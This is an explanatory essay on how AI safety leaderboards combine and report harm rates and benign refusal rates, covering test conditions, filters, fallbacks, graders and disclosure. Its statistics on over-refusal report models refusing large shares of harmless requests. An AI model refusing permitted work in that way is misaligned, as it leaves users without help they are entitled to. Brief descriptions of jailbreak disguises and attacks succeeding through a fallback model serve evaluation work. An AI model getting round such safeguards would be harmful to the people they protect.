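The problem with composite scores is that there are many reasonable ways to calculate them. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining a safety score x with a capability score y. The first is the simple average, (x + y)/2. The second is the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), which gives extra credit for a very high score on either measure. The leaderboard uses the third, 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2), which measures how close a model is to perfect scores on both, because it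 rewards balance. HiveTrace, which ranks the filters that screen content for AI systems, uses the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), so that the lower score pulls the result down.

The same formulas can combine a model's rate of refusing harmful requests with its rate of answering harmless ones. The table below shows the results for Models A and B, a model that refuses everything, and Model C, which refuses 75% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones.

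| Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, 80% on refusals | 92.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Simple average | 84.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Root mean square | 85.2 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| Distance from perfect | 78.7 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 29.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 81.7 | 92.4 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

Under the weighted mean, the model that refuses everything beats Model C. Counting harmless requests keeps such a model from ranking first, but a heavy enough weight on refusals can still put it above a mediocre but usable model. The harmonic mean gives the model that refuses everything a zero. However, it would also sharply lower the overall score of a model that did poorly on a set of unusually hard harmless prompts, so it isn't automatically fairer.

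A composite can also hide large changes. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of SecureBio's benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. If refusals of hazardous prompts made up 70% of the composite, its score would have risen from 80.5 to 86.3, overtaking Grok 4.7, which would score about 85.4 on its latest results. The score would have risen because Anthropic's safeguards had become less restrictive for users with benign requests, but someone who saw only the composite might think that Opus 5.5 had become better at refusing dangerous ones.

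Rankings also give developers something to aim at. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company trained one of NVIDIA's open models to resist misuse. The first stage cut the model's FORTRESS risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages cut it to 15.3 but raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 8.0% to 12.5%. Those later stages would improve the model's score on any composite that puts more than 45% of its weight on the risk score, as a refusal-weighted index would. An intelligence analyst whose harmless requests are now refused more often might prefer the first-stage model. Scale AI published both scores, so readers can decide which version they prefer.

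There is also statistical evidence against relying on one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a method from educational testing to analyse 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. They found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strict a model is about refusing, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. They also warn that benchmarks duplicate one another. Averaging several tests of direct harmful requests may therefore count strictness several times while appearing to cover a broad range of risks.

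Many comparisons don't require weighting the two rates, because a model that is better on both is better under any sensible formula. For 18 of the 26 models that Scale AI lists with both scores, some other model has both a lower risk score and a lower over-refusal score. Some of those gaps are tiny, but a buyer who cared only about these two measures could start with the remaining eight. The choice among those eight depends on what the buyer wants the model for, which a leaderboard's publisher can't know.

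The case for showing both rates is therefore stronger, but a leaderboard can still have a headline number. It can show a composite score with its weight and the two rates beside it, and let readers sort by the composite or either rate. Libra-Leaderboard already lets users sort by any of its measures, but it includes over-sensitivity to harmless prompts in its safety score, so users have to expand that score to see how often a model refuses harmless requests.

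## Must every harm rate be published with a benign refusal rate?

Publishing the two rates side by side, known here as paired reporting, matters most when harmful requests are rare, as they are in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. Two models might handle them like this:

| | Harm rate | Unsafe answers | Benign refusal rate | Wrongful refusals |
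|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20 | 30% | 299,700 |
| Model B | 4% | 40 | 3% | 29,970 |

Choosing model A over model B prevents 20 unsafe answers but causes 269,730 extra wrongful refusals, or about 13,500 for each unsafe answer prevented. Someone who saw only the harm rates would think A was twice as safe.

That ratio depends heavily on the mix of requests. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, A would give 10 fewer unsafe answers than B and wrongly refuse 135 more requests, or 13.5 refusals per unsafe answer prevented. A balanced test set can therefore make the ratio look about a thousand times lower than it is in use.

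Refusal rates from deliberately hard test sets can't be applied to real traffic. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 2.1 refused 73% of 80,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts and 99.8% of a harder set of about 1,000, but these figures don't show that it refused most of what people asked it.

A developer can estimate the benign refusal rate in ordinary use by sampling real conversations, as Beam's developers did. The harm rate is harder to estimate that way. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 harmful requests. Model A would answer about two of them unsafely and model B about four, too small a difference to tell the models apart. Testers therefore need specially collected harmful prompts, and the resulting rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how many unsafe answers the public will get.

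### Nine models that refuse dangerous requests

Real models can differ even more than A and B. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in 47 sets of three, and those in each set share a task but differ in the target protein. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin.

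The target determines the tier. Benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline targets come from organisms that require a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets are toxins and proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers also wrote 15 clearly dangerous requests, with no medical or defensive purpose, that any well-designed model should refuse. They sent every request to every model five times with the same short system prompt.

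The live results table in Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, from the company behind the study, has nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests:

| Model | Clearly dangerous requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
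| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95% | 91% |

On the clearly dangerous requests alone, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 tied for first place, but Kimi also refused nine in ten requests about ordinary human proteins.

Fifteen dangerous prompts are too few to show small differences in harm rates. Two of the three graders also changed before Opus 4.8 was added to the table, so its 57% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap between 3% and 91%.

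The older versions of Opus make an even better case for publishing both rates. A report on harmful requests alone would have shown no change between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, because both refused every clearly dangerous request and every dual-use one. But refusals of benign requests rose from 33% to 77%. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and 21 of them were benign.

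Opus 4.7 may still have become safer in ways this test couldn't detect, because it had no room to improve on 100% and Weidener and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. But no one could argue that the extra refusals were justified without knowing about them.

### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues first released OR-Bench in 2024, and its results mostly cover models from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model write harmful prompts and turn each into five harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models voted on whether the new prompts were safe. The researchers tested 32 models on about 600 toxic prompts and on the hard set of harmless ones, most of which several leading models had already refused.

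One study found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, so models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. Claude models were among the safest and refused the most harmless prompts, while Mistral's models refused very few harmless prompts but answered about 20% more of the toxic ones than Claude did.

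The GPT-3.5 Turbo releases fit the same pattern. Over three releases, the refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. GPT-4 refused about as few harmless prompts as that release and was much safer on toxic ones.

Later studies disagree about how general the pattern is. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a correlation of 0.91 across 16 combinations of model and agent software. The benchmark has 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a biological hazard, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. LatchBio attributes this to safeguards that respond to words such as "pathogen", which the hazardous tasks were written to avoid.

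Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, using OR-Bench's own prompts. Much of the disagreement comes from Airavata, a small model built for Hindi, which refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of the toxic ones unsafely. For the other 20 models, the rates in their results give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers, though the tradeoff is weaker than in OR-Bench.

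The two studies also measure different things. Cui and colleagues count how often a model refuses toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas count how often it gives an unsafe answer. A model that answers toxic prompts with harmless advice scores badly on the first measure but well on the second.

The argument for paired reporting depends on the models that don't fit the correlation between the two rates. If the correlation were perfect, readers could work out one rate from the other, so a strong correlation is not, by itself, a good reason to publish both. The nine models in RefusalBench show how large the exceptions can be.

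### Is over-refusal a safety problem?

One objection to publishing the two rates together is that needless refusals are a matter of product quality, like slow responses or bad prose, and don't belong in a safety report. Some organisations' practices fit this view, whether or not they would defend it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes more than 24,000 test prompts per language, designed to replicate hazardous scenarios, and safety grades for each hazard. Scale AI measures over-refusal but leaves it out of its ranking.

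A harm rate is hard to interpret without the benign refusal rate, because a model can get a perfect harm rate by refusing everything. This is true even when the benign refusals themselves endanger nobody, as when a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process.

Some needless refusals also do harm. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, gives the example of a public service that won't answer a question about preventing drug use because it mentions drugs, or a question about cybersecurity awareness because it mentions malware. Someone who needed that information might go without it or find a worse source.

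Refusals also compound over a long task, so a benign refusal rate that is a nuisance in a chatbot can make an agent useless. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an automated research pipeline entirely. If each of ten steps had an independent 3% chance of a refusal, the pipeline would finish 74% of the time. At 30% per step, it would finish less than 3% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, so actual completion rates may differ.

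### What if the harm is catastrophic?

For the gravest harms, a slightly lower harm rate may be worth a great many wrongful refusals. In the example of one million requests, model A is the better choice if one unsafe answer is worse than about 13,500 wrongful refusals. Helping someone start a pandemic would be far worse than that, but helping with a minor online fraud probably wouldn't be.

TAIRC's essay accepts this reasoning, though it argues for reporting both rates. It says an institution in a high-consequence field may rationally accept more false refusals. Anthropic makes a similar judgement about cybersecurity when it allows Fable 5.1's safeguards to block some harmless work.

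This is a good reason to give the harm rate more weight, but not to withhold the benign refusal rate, because a buyer who would accept 13,500 refusals to prevent one unsafe answer might not accept 13 million. The argument also assumes that extra refusals prevent harm. Airavata shows that a model can refuse often and still be unsafe, and the 21 benign requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused contained nothing dangerous.

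The benefit of one model's caution also depends on what other models will do. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), the study behind SecureBio's refusal tracker, tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that they should refuse for ordinary users. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. Someone Claude turned away could therefore get some kind of answer to most of these questions elsewhere. That answer might be bad, since the researchers didn't check whether the information was accurate or usable, and a stronger model's answer might have been more dangerous. Still, a lower harm rate justifies fewer benign refusals when people can easily get the same help from another model.

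### Where do partial answers go?

Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond without either refusing or giving the full harmful answer. OpenAI trains its models to respond this way. If a model gives many such answers, its harm rate and benign refusal rate may not describe it well.

Safe partial answers to harmful requests don't raise the harm rate. Partial answers to harmless requests are harder to score, because they may be nearly as good as a full answer or nearly as bad as a refusal.

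The benign refusal rate can change a lot depending on whether partial answers count as refusals. Across 18 of the 19 models in RefusalBench, the rate was 20%. Another 18% of responses to benign requests hedged and left out something substantive, so the rate would be 38% if those counted as refusals. BioTIER's graders instead count a partial answer as an answer if it contains some of what the user asked for, and count general information as a refusal if it doesn't.

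Weidener and colleagues also show that labeling each response as either a refusal or an answer can hide partial answers to riskier requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use requests and fully answered 16%. Most of the rest received partial answers with caveats. These could be sensible general guidance or most of a dangerous protocol with a warning attached, and the researchers say they would need to study the content to find out.

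The remedy is to keep the benign refusal rate and add a figure for partial answers. Yuan and colleagues score the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer) and report the results separately for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. With one extra column, a developer could publish the shares of harmless requests that its model answered fully, answered partly and refused.

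Uncertainty about partial answers affects harm rates more than benign refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same responses. Across the models being tested, the two graders' benign refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harm rates correlated at only 0.36. The graders disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A publisher that reported only the more reliable of the two figures would therefore report the benign refusal rate.

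### Would pairing make models less safe?

It is reasonable to worry that developers who have to publish their benign refusal rates will weaken their safeguards, since that is the easiest way to lower the rate. Weidener and colleagues note that developers already compete to have the fewest false refusals, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo a fall in needless refusals came with more harmful answers.

Publishing only the harm rate gives developers an incentive to refuse anything that looks suspicious, while publishing only the benign refusal rate gives them an incentive to answer even harmful requests. When both rates are published together, a developer that improves one by worsening the other has to show the loss as well as the gain. Marshall and colleagues publish their two scores side by side for this reason.

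Their results also show that the two rates can move separately. They tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Each model's score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google made Gemini much stricter on hazardous prompts without making it noticeably less useful on harmless ones. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive but barely improved on the harmless prompts, because they already answered nearly all of them. Anyone who looked only at their benign refusal rates would have missed the change.

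Better training can reduce needless refusals too. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the refusals in training data into a stock phrase, such as "I can't help with that", and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while preserving safety. A developer under pressure to improve its benign refusal rate can therefore do so without weakening its safeguards, although weakening them may be quicker.

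I would expect some developers to take the quick route.

 

### Who decides what is harmless?

Developers have different usage policies, so a request that one company considers harmless may break another's rules. TAIRC's essay argues that the right response also depends on who is asking and what the system is for. For example, 149 of BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts are about dual-use research, and Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse these 149 for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.

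RefusalBench shows how much the labels can matter. Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of benign requests refused

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 and ranks eighth of the 19 models if "harmful" means the dual-use tier, but it scores 0.92 and ranks second if "harmful" means the 15 clearly dangerous requests. Many of the dual-use requests could have a legitimate purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be developed into an antidote. Whether Gemini seems badly calibrated or one of the best models in the study therefore depends on whether the reader thinks a model should help with such requests.

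Companies can disagree about what counts as harmful, just as they can about what counts as benign. Anthropic counts detailed advice on safer injection as harmful, and another company might not, but both can publish a harm rate and explain their rules. They can do the same for benign refusal rates.

Testers can also avoid much of the dispute by choosing requests that any plausible policy would allow. RefusalBench's benign tier comes close, because it would be odd for a developer to ban research on ordinary human proteins. Four of the nine models in the table still refused more than half of those requests, so differences in policy can't fully explain the refusals.

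### How much should pairing require?

At minimum, paired reporting means printing the benign refusal rate alongside the harm rate. This takes little work, since XSTest and OR-Bench already supply harmless prompts, and it is enough to expose a model that refuses everything. Anthropic prints both rates in its system cards, while OpenAI shows its results on harmless requests in a chart. A harm rate alone can still be useful for quickly comparing versions internally, but a publisher that uses one to rank models or advertise an improvement should print the benign refusal rate too.

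Publishing both rates can still mislead readers if the harmless test questions are mostly about other subjects. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmless biology questions and no other harmless questions, and biology makes up 1% of the harmless test set. Its benign refusal rate would be 0.5%. If the developer printed that beside a low harm rate for biological weapons, readers would conclude that the safeguards barely affect harmless use, even though the model refuses half of biologists' harmless questions.

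A stronger requirement is therefore to measure both rates on the same topics. RefusalBench does this most strictly. It changes only the target protein and checks that the prompts in each tier are similar in length. BioTIER's two sets are both about biology, but the harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones. A model that simply tends to refuse long, practical questions could appear to be recognizing hazardous ones.

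Producing a matching benign refusal rate for each harm rate takes work. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. It would be unreasonable to expect that much work for every minor harm a developer tests. It is fair to expect it when a developer makes a specific claim about a serious harm, such as biological weapons, because harmless requests are also most likely to be refused in those areas.

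The strictest version of this requirement would have developers report both rates for the same deployed configuration, meaning the model together with the filters and instructions that customers get. LatchBio found that a filter in front of GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of routine biology tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. If a developer measured its harm rate with such a filter on and its benign refusal rate with the filter off, both figures could be correct, but no customer could use a product that had both rates.

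The test dates for the two rates also need to match. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May, none of its refusals came from an API-level filter, but by July almost all of them did. A harm rate from July beside a benign refusal rate from May would describe two different systems with the same name.

Anthropic's main table doesn't meet this requirement, because the company ran both tests without its production safeguards. Its figures are a fair pair for the model alone, useful to researchers who want to know what training achieved. Customers also need a pair measured with the safeguards on, and a company that treats verified researchers or flagged users differently would need a separate pair for each group.

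## Which test conditions must be disclosed?

A reader who knows only the product's name can't tell what Anthropic tested. In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic reports running its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, but the results table lists the same tests under Fable 5.1. Both names are accurate because Anthropic switched off the safeguards that separate the two products for these tests. Elsewhere in the card, however, "Fable 5.1" means the model with its safeguards on, which is what the public uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest release, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted organisations.

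### The model or the whole system?

OpenAI also ran Astra's main safety tests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was safe enough. Such tests are useful because filters can fail, but they should produce more unsafe responses than users see with the safeguards on.

A filter can block a harmless request that the model would have answered, but it can't make the model answer one that it would have refused. So for harmless requests:

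deployed benign refusal rate = the model's own benign refusal rate + the share of harmless requests that the model would have answered but the filter blocks

The last term can't be negative, so a test of the model alone will understate how often users meet a refusal, unless the filter never makes a mistake. For harmful requests the filter helps:

deployed harm rate = the model's own harm rate − the share of harmful requests that the model would have answered unsafely but the filter stops

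Testing the model alone therefore makes a product look both more helpful and more dangerous than it is.

The difference can be large, as it was for GPT-5.5 in LatchBio's biology tests. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of Anthropic's harmless prompts with its safeguards off. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it said the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and some of the sessions must have been harmful. But if the safeguards triggered in 1% of sessions, and nine in ten of those were harmful, they would still have interrupted harmless users in one session out of 1,000, compared with the one harmless request in 10,000 that the model refused without them.

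Some of these blocks are deliberate. Fable 5.1's safeguards let users look for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic considers searching binaries more useful to attackers, who often don't have the source code, but accepts that some people have innocent reasons for doing it. For example, someone checking an old program whose source code is lost would be blocked, and the main table of benign refusals leaves out that block.

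Each table needs its own label stating the test conditions, because a single statement at the front of a document isn't enough when conditions vary between tests. In the tests in its card, for example, OpenAI switched on Astra's protections for under-18s when testing those protections, but ran the conversations about self-harm and violence both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations.

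### When a block isn't a refusal

Many blocked requests to Fable still get an answer, but from a different model. Anthropic tells users that when a classifier flags a request, one of its Opus models may respond instead, which it calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests fall back to Opus 5 because it knows less biology than Fable 5 and so can't help a malicious user as much.

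Refusal tests have no obvious category for prompts that are moved to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes this happening when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus. Calling this a refusal would be harsh, because Opus can surely explain what protein is. But calling it a normal answer would be too generous, especially if the user had chosen Fable for a hard problem that Opus can't solve. The best solution is to report these fallbacks as a separate figure.

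Fallbacks also complicate the harm rate. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's attack tests on the safeguarded product, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, Opus. A harm rate for Fable with its safeguards on is therefore partly a harm rate for Opus, and it would be wrong to read it as a measure of Fable's training.

Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two products have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the gap reflects only the safeguards' effect. Anthropic could publish the same comparison for its refusal tests.

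*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a good case for publishing results both with and without safeguards, though the models it uses are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge of dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The study judged o1 safe enough to offer through a controlled API, provided that OpenAI kept the weights secure, since a thief could retrain the model to comply. Customers mostly need the results with safeguards on, but a government worried about theft needs to know what the model can do without them.

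### Should testers run open models without filters?

Artificial Analysis leaves developers' filters in place for closed models but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without filters. It says this simulates how a motivated actor could use each model.

Testing OpenAI's model with its filter and the open model without one is a fair test of misuse. A criminal can't switch off a filter on OpenAI's servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. If the testers added a filter to the open model, they would be measuring a protection that the criminal would leave out. The index covers harms with no legitimate use, where the behaviour of determined attackers matters most.

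Most people who use an open model aren't attackers, though. A bank that builds a customer service bot on one can add a filter that its customers can't remove. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two older models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, each get "Fair" through the ordinary API and "Good" with output moderation, which screens the model's answers. The bank would want to compare the moderated version with closed systems, because that is the version it would deploy.

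The choice also affects harmless requests. A closed model loses points when its developer's filter blocks one by mistake, but an open model tested without a filter avoids that penalty. Because the index gives refusals more than half the weight, a filter that blocked an extra 10% of harmful requests and an extra 10% of harmless ones would still raise the score.

Artificial Analysis has therefore chosen a good setup for testing what a criminal could do with each model, but a weaker one for its stated aim of helping users choose. It could keep the ranking and add a second result for each open model, tested with a named filter. That result would depend on the choice of filter, but MLCommons' list shows that a leaderboard can present both versions without much trouble. The launch article also separates API blocks from model refusals, which helps readers see how much of a closed model's score comes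 from its filters.

### System prompts

Anthropic's tests with and without the claude.ai system prompt give different rankings of its own models. These are the harm rates of the four models that it tested both ways, from best to worst:

| Place | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5, 3.06% | Fable 5, 0.46% |
| 2 | Sonnet 5, 3.33% | Fable 5.1, 0.47% |
| 3 | Opus 5, 3.66% | Sonnet 5, 0.80% |
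| 4 | Fable 5.1, 5.33% | Opus 5, 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 ranks clearly last in one column and ties for first in another. Anthropic could therefore truthfully describe it as its worst recent release on harmful requests or as one of its best.

Neither column fits a company that builds its own product on the API, because such a company normally writes its own system prompt, which may be a few lines about tone and opening hours. Unless it adds safety instructions, it should expect a harm rate closer to the left-hand column. Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to fix problems in the model. Fable 5 was worse than earlier models at handling self-harm and child safety, and Anthropic largely dealt with this in June by updating the prompt on claude.ai. Developers using the API didn't get that fix automatically.

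Readers can't correct for a system prompt by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because models respond to the same instruction differently. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta) tested how often one model each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic over-complied, meaning it gave a substantive answer when it should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred. Each model was given 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts under two system prompts, one of which told it to seek clarification. Only GPT-4.1-mini over-complied less often when given that instruction. Over-compliance rates across the four models ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%.

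Gupta's prompts weren't dangerous, so this isn't direct evidence about harm rates. XSTest offers some direct evidence, although it dates from 2023. Mistral 7B needed a safety prompt to refuse most harmful questions, while Llama 2 refused nearly all of them without one. A leaderboard that gave every model the same safety prompt would make models that depend on it look safer than they are without it.

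Leaderboards can avoid that by using no system prompt. HELM Safety runs Röttger and colleagues' XSTest this way, and also SimpleSafetyTests, although Stanford AIMS notes that the latter was originally run with two system prompts. Leaving out the prompt is simple and easy to repeat, but it favours developers who put their safety measures into training over those who put some of them into the prompt. Fable 5.1 would rank last of the four Claude models in such a test, even though it is one of the safest of them when used on claude.ai.

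### One conversation or many?

A tester can start a new conversation for each prompt or send them all in one. Gupta concluded that sending prompts in sequence had caused a string of refusals that first looked like a flaw specific to Claude Haiku 4.5. In the original analysis, Haiku was the only model to show this pattern on ambiguous prompts. Gupta reached this conclusion after repeating the experiment in three runs, with a separate session for each prompt.

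This probably happens because a model reads the whole thread before it answers, so once it has refused a few times, those refusals influence its next response. The finding that the models over-comply held up in the new analysis, but anyone who had used the first version to choose between Haiku and another model would have relied on a difference that the test created.

Separate sessions should be the default for testing single requests, but they can miss the effect of safeguards that use a person's history. OpenAI's safety context, for example, is meant to detect risks that build up over several conversations, so it has no history to use when every test user is new. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to measure, and the report should state whether the test used separate sessions or kept each user's history.

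Tests with several turns also need a source of user messages. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6, which writes each message in response to the tested model's last answer. In one of its 2025 tests, OpenAI instead replayed messages that people had written while attacking particular models. OpenAI (2025) warned that this isn't a strict comparison, because other models may have weaknesses that those messages don't probe. A fixed script does ensure that every model receives identical messages. A simulated user is more realistic, but replacing Opus 4.6 with a more persuasive model could lower every score.

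### The grader

OpenAI's test was part of an exercise in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI reached Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and usually left reasoning on. OpenAI didn't aim for an exact comparison, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them.

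In one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding distracting instructions. A language model graded the answers, and Claude scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. This conclusion is fairly credible because it discounts most of OpenAI's own lead.

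The grader usually passed blunt refusals but often marked subtler ones as failures. In one prompt, a landlord who disliked older people, disabled people and families with babies wanted something professional to tell them. Sonnet 4 explicitly refused to help with discrimination and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and advised applying them equally to everyone, which the grader marked as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the two Claude models.

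A grader like this can make two equally safe models look very different. Suppose both give unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests. The grader also wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers from the first model, which refuses bluntly, and 6% of those from the second, which redirects people to something lawful. Their measured harm rates would be about 3% and 8%. The problem has probably grown since 2025, because OpenAI now trains its models to redirect people this way.

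OpenAI's choice of metric made the errors matter more because it scored only the 10% of answers that the grader considered most harmful, rather than averaging all of them. With about 1,200 attempts, that is 120 answers. If a perfectly safe model had 5% of its answers wrongly marked as completely harmful, all 60 would be among those 120, and the model would score 0.5 out of 1, compared with 0.95 on a plain average. Focusing on the worst answers is reasonable because an attacker needs only one success, but it calls for a person to check them.

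OpenAI found too few grading errors to explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the other models. An imperfect grader can therefore still detect large gaps between models, but small gaps may be due to grading errors.

OpenAI gives examples of its grader's errors but no error rate. Al Hasan and Biswas found a weak correlation between two graders' harm rates, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's grader. Besides naming the grader, a publisher should therefore have people label a sample of each model's answers and report, for each model, how often the grader agreed with those labels. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't have shown that the errors of OpenAI's grader fell mostly on Claude.

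Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from tests that present the requests differently and use different graders. The original version of HarmBench disguises its requests with 16 attack methods and grades the responses with a classifier based on Llama 2. Stanford AIMS explains that HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests directly and uses its own grader. A developer that quoted a HarmBench score from the first setup beside a rival's score from the second would be comparing resistance to attack with refusal of plain requests.

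### Reasoning, repeats and versions

Many models can reason before they answer, and users can often choose how much. More reasoning isn't always safer. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did better with reasoning off. Anthropic now reports results with reasoning on for models that always reason, such as Fable 5.1, and combines the results from both modes for models that offer a choice. The combined number may not match the harm rate in either mode. For example, a model with a harm rate of 2% in one mode and 6% in the other would be listed at 4% if the two had equal weight. Customers who can choose the mode would be better served by both figures.

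Models also vary in their answers to the same prompt, so testers should repeat each prompt and state the margin of error. Gupta's revised analysis used three runs, and Anthropic uses eight for one of its automated attack tests. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks. Even a result of 0% needs a margin, because zero refusals in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Anthropic's table gives no margin for Fable 5.1's benign refusal rate of 0%. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at three divided by the number of independent prompts, so no refusals in 300 prompts is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, and none in 30,000 with up to about 0.01%.

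Even a simple detail like the model version is easy to get wrong. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" in the labels of several charts. It also corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 had done best on one test from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after publication because it had configured the test incorrectly. None of these were refusal results, but the same teams can make the same mistakes when reporting refusals. Both companies recorded the changes in public logs, and leaderboards should do the same.

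Every published rate needs the date of the test as well as the version name, because a company can change the safeguards without changing the name. Fable 5 was answering the protein question normally by the time Understanding AI's article appeared, only days after the question had triggered a downgrade. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

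### Does disclosure help attackers?

A developer might object that describing its safeguards would help people get around them. That is true of some details. Most of what readers need identifies the configuration without revealing how it works:

| Identifies the configuration | Reveals how it works |
|---|---|
| Whether filters were on, and their version or date | The filters' code, training data or thresholds |
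| The broad topics that they cover | The exact words or signals that trigger them |
| Whether a blocked request gets a refusal or a fallback | Attacks that still get through |
| The overall share of harmless requests that they block | Block rates for narrow topics that the filters cover poorly |

Companies already publish much of what is in the left-hand column. Anthropic tells users on its help page that requests about building malware, and many about virology, may go to another model, but it doesn't explain there what in a request triggers the classifier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses three plain descriptions for the access that companies gave outside testers: the normal filters on, the filters off, and a "helpful-only" model with neither filters nor safety training. Any company could put one of these descriptions beside a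 refusal figure without helping attackers.

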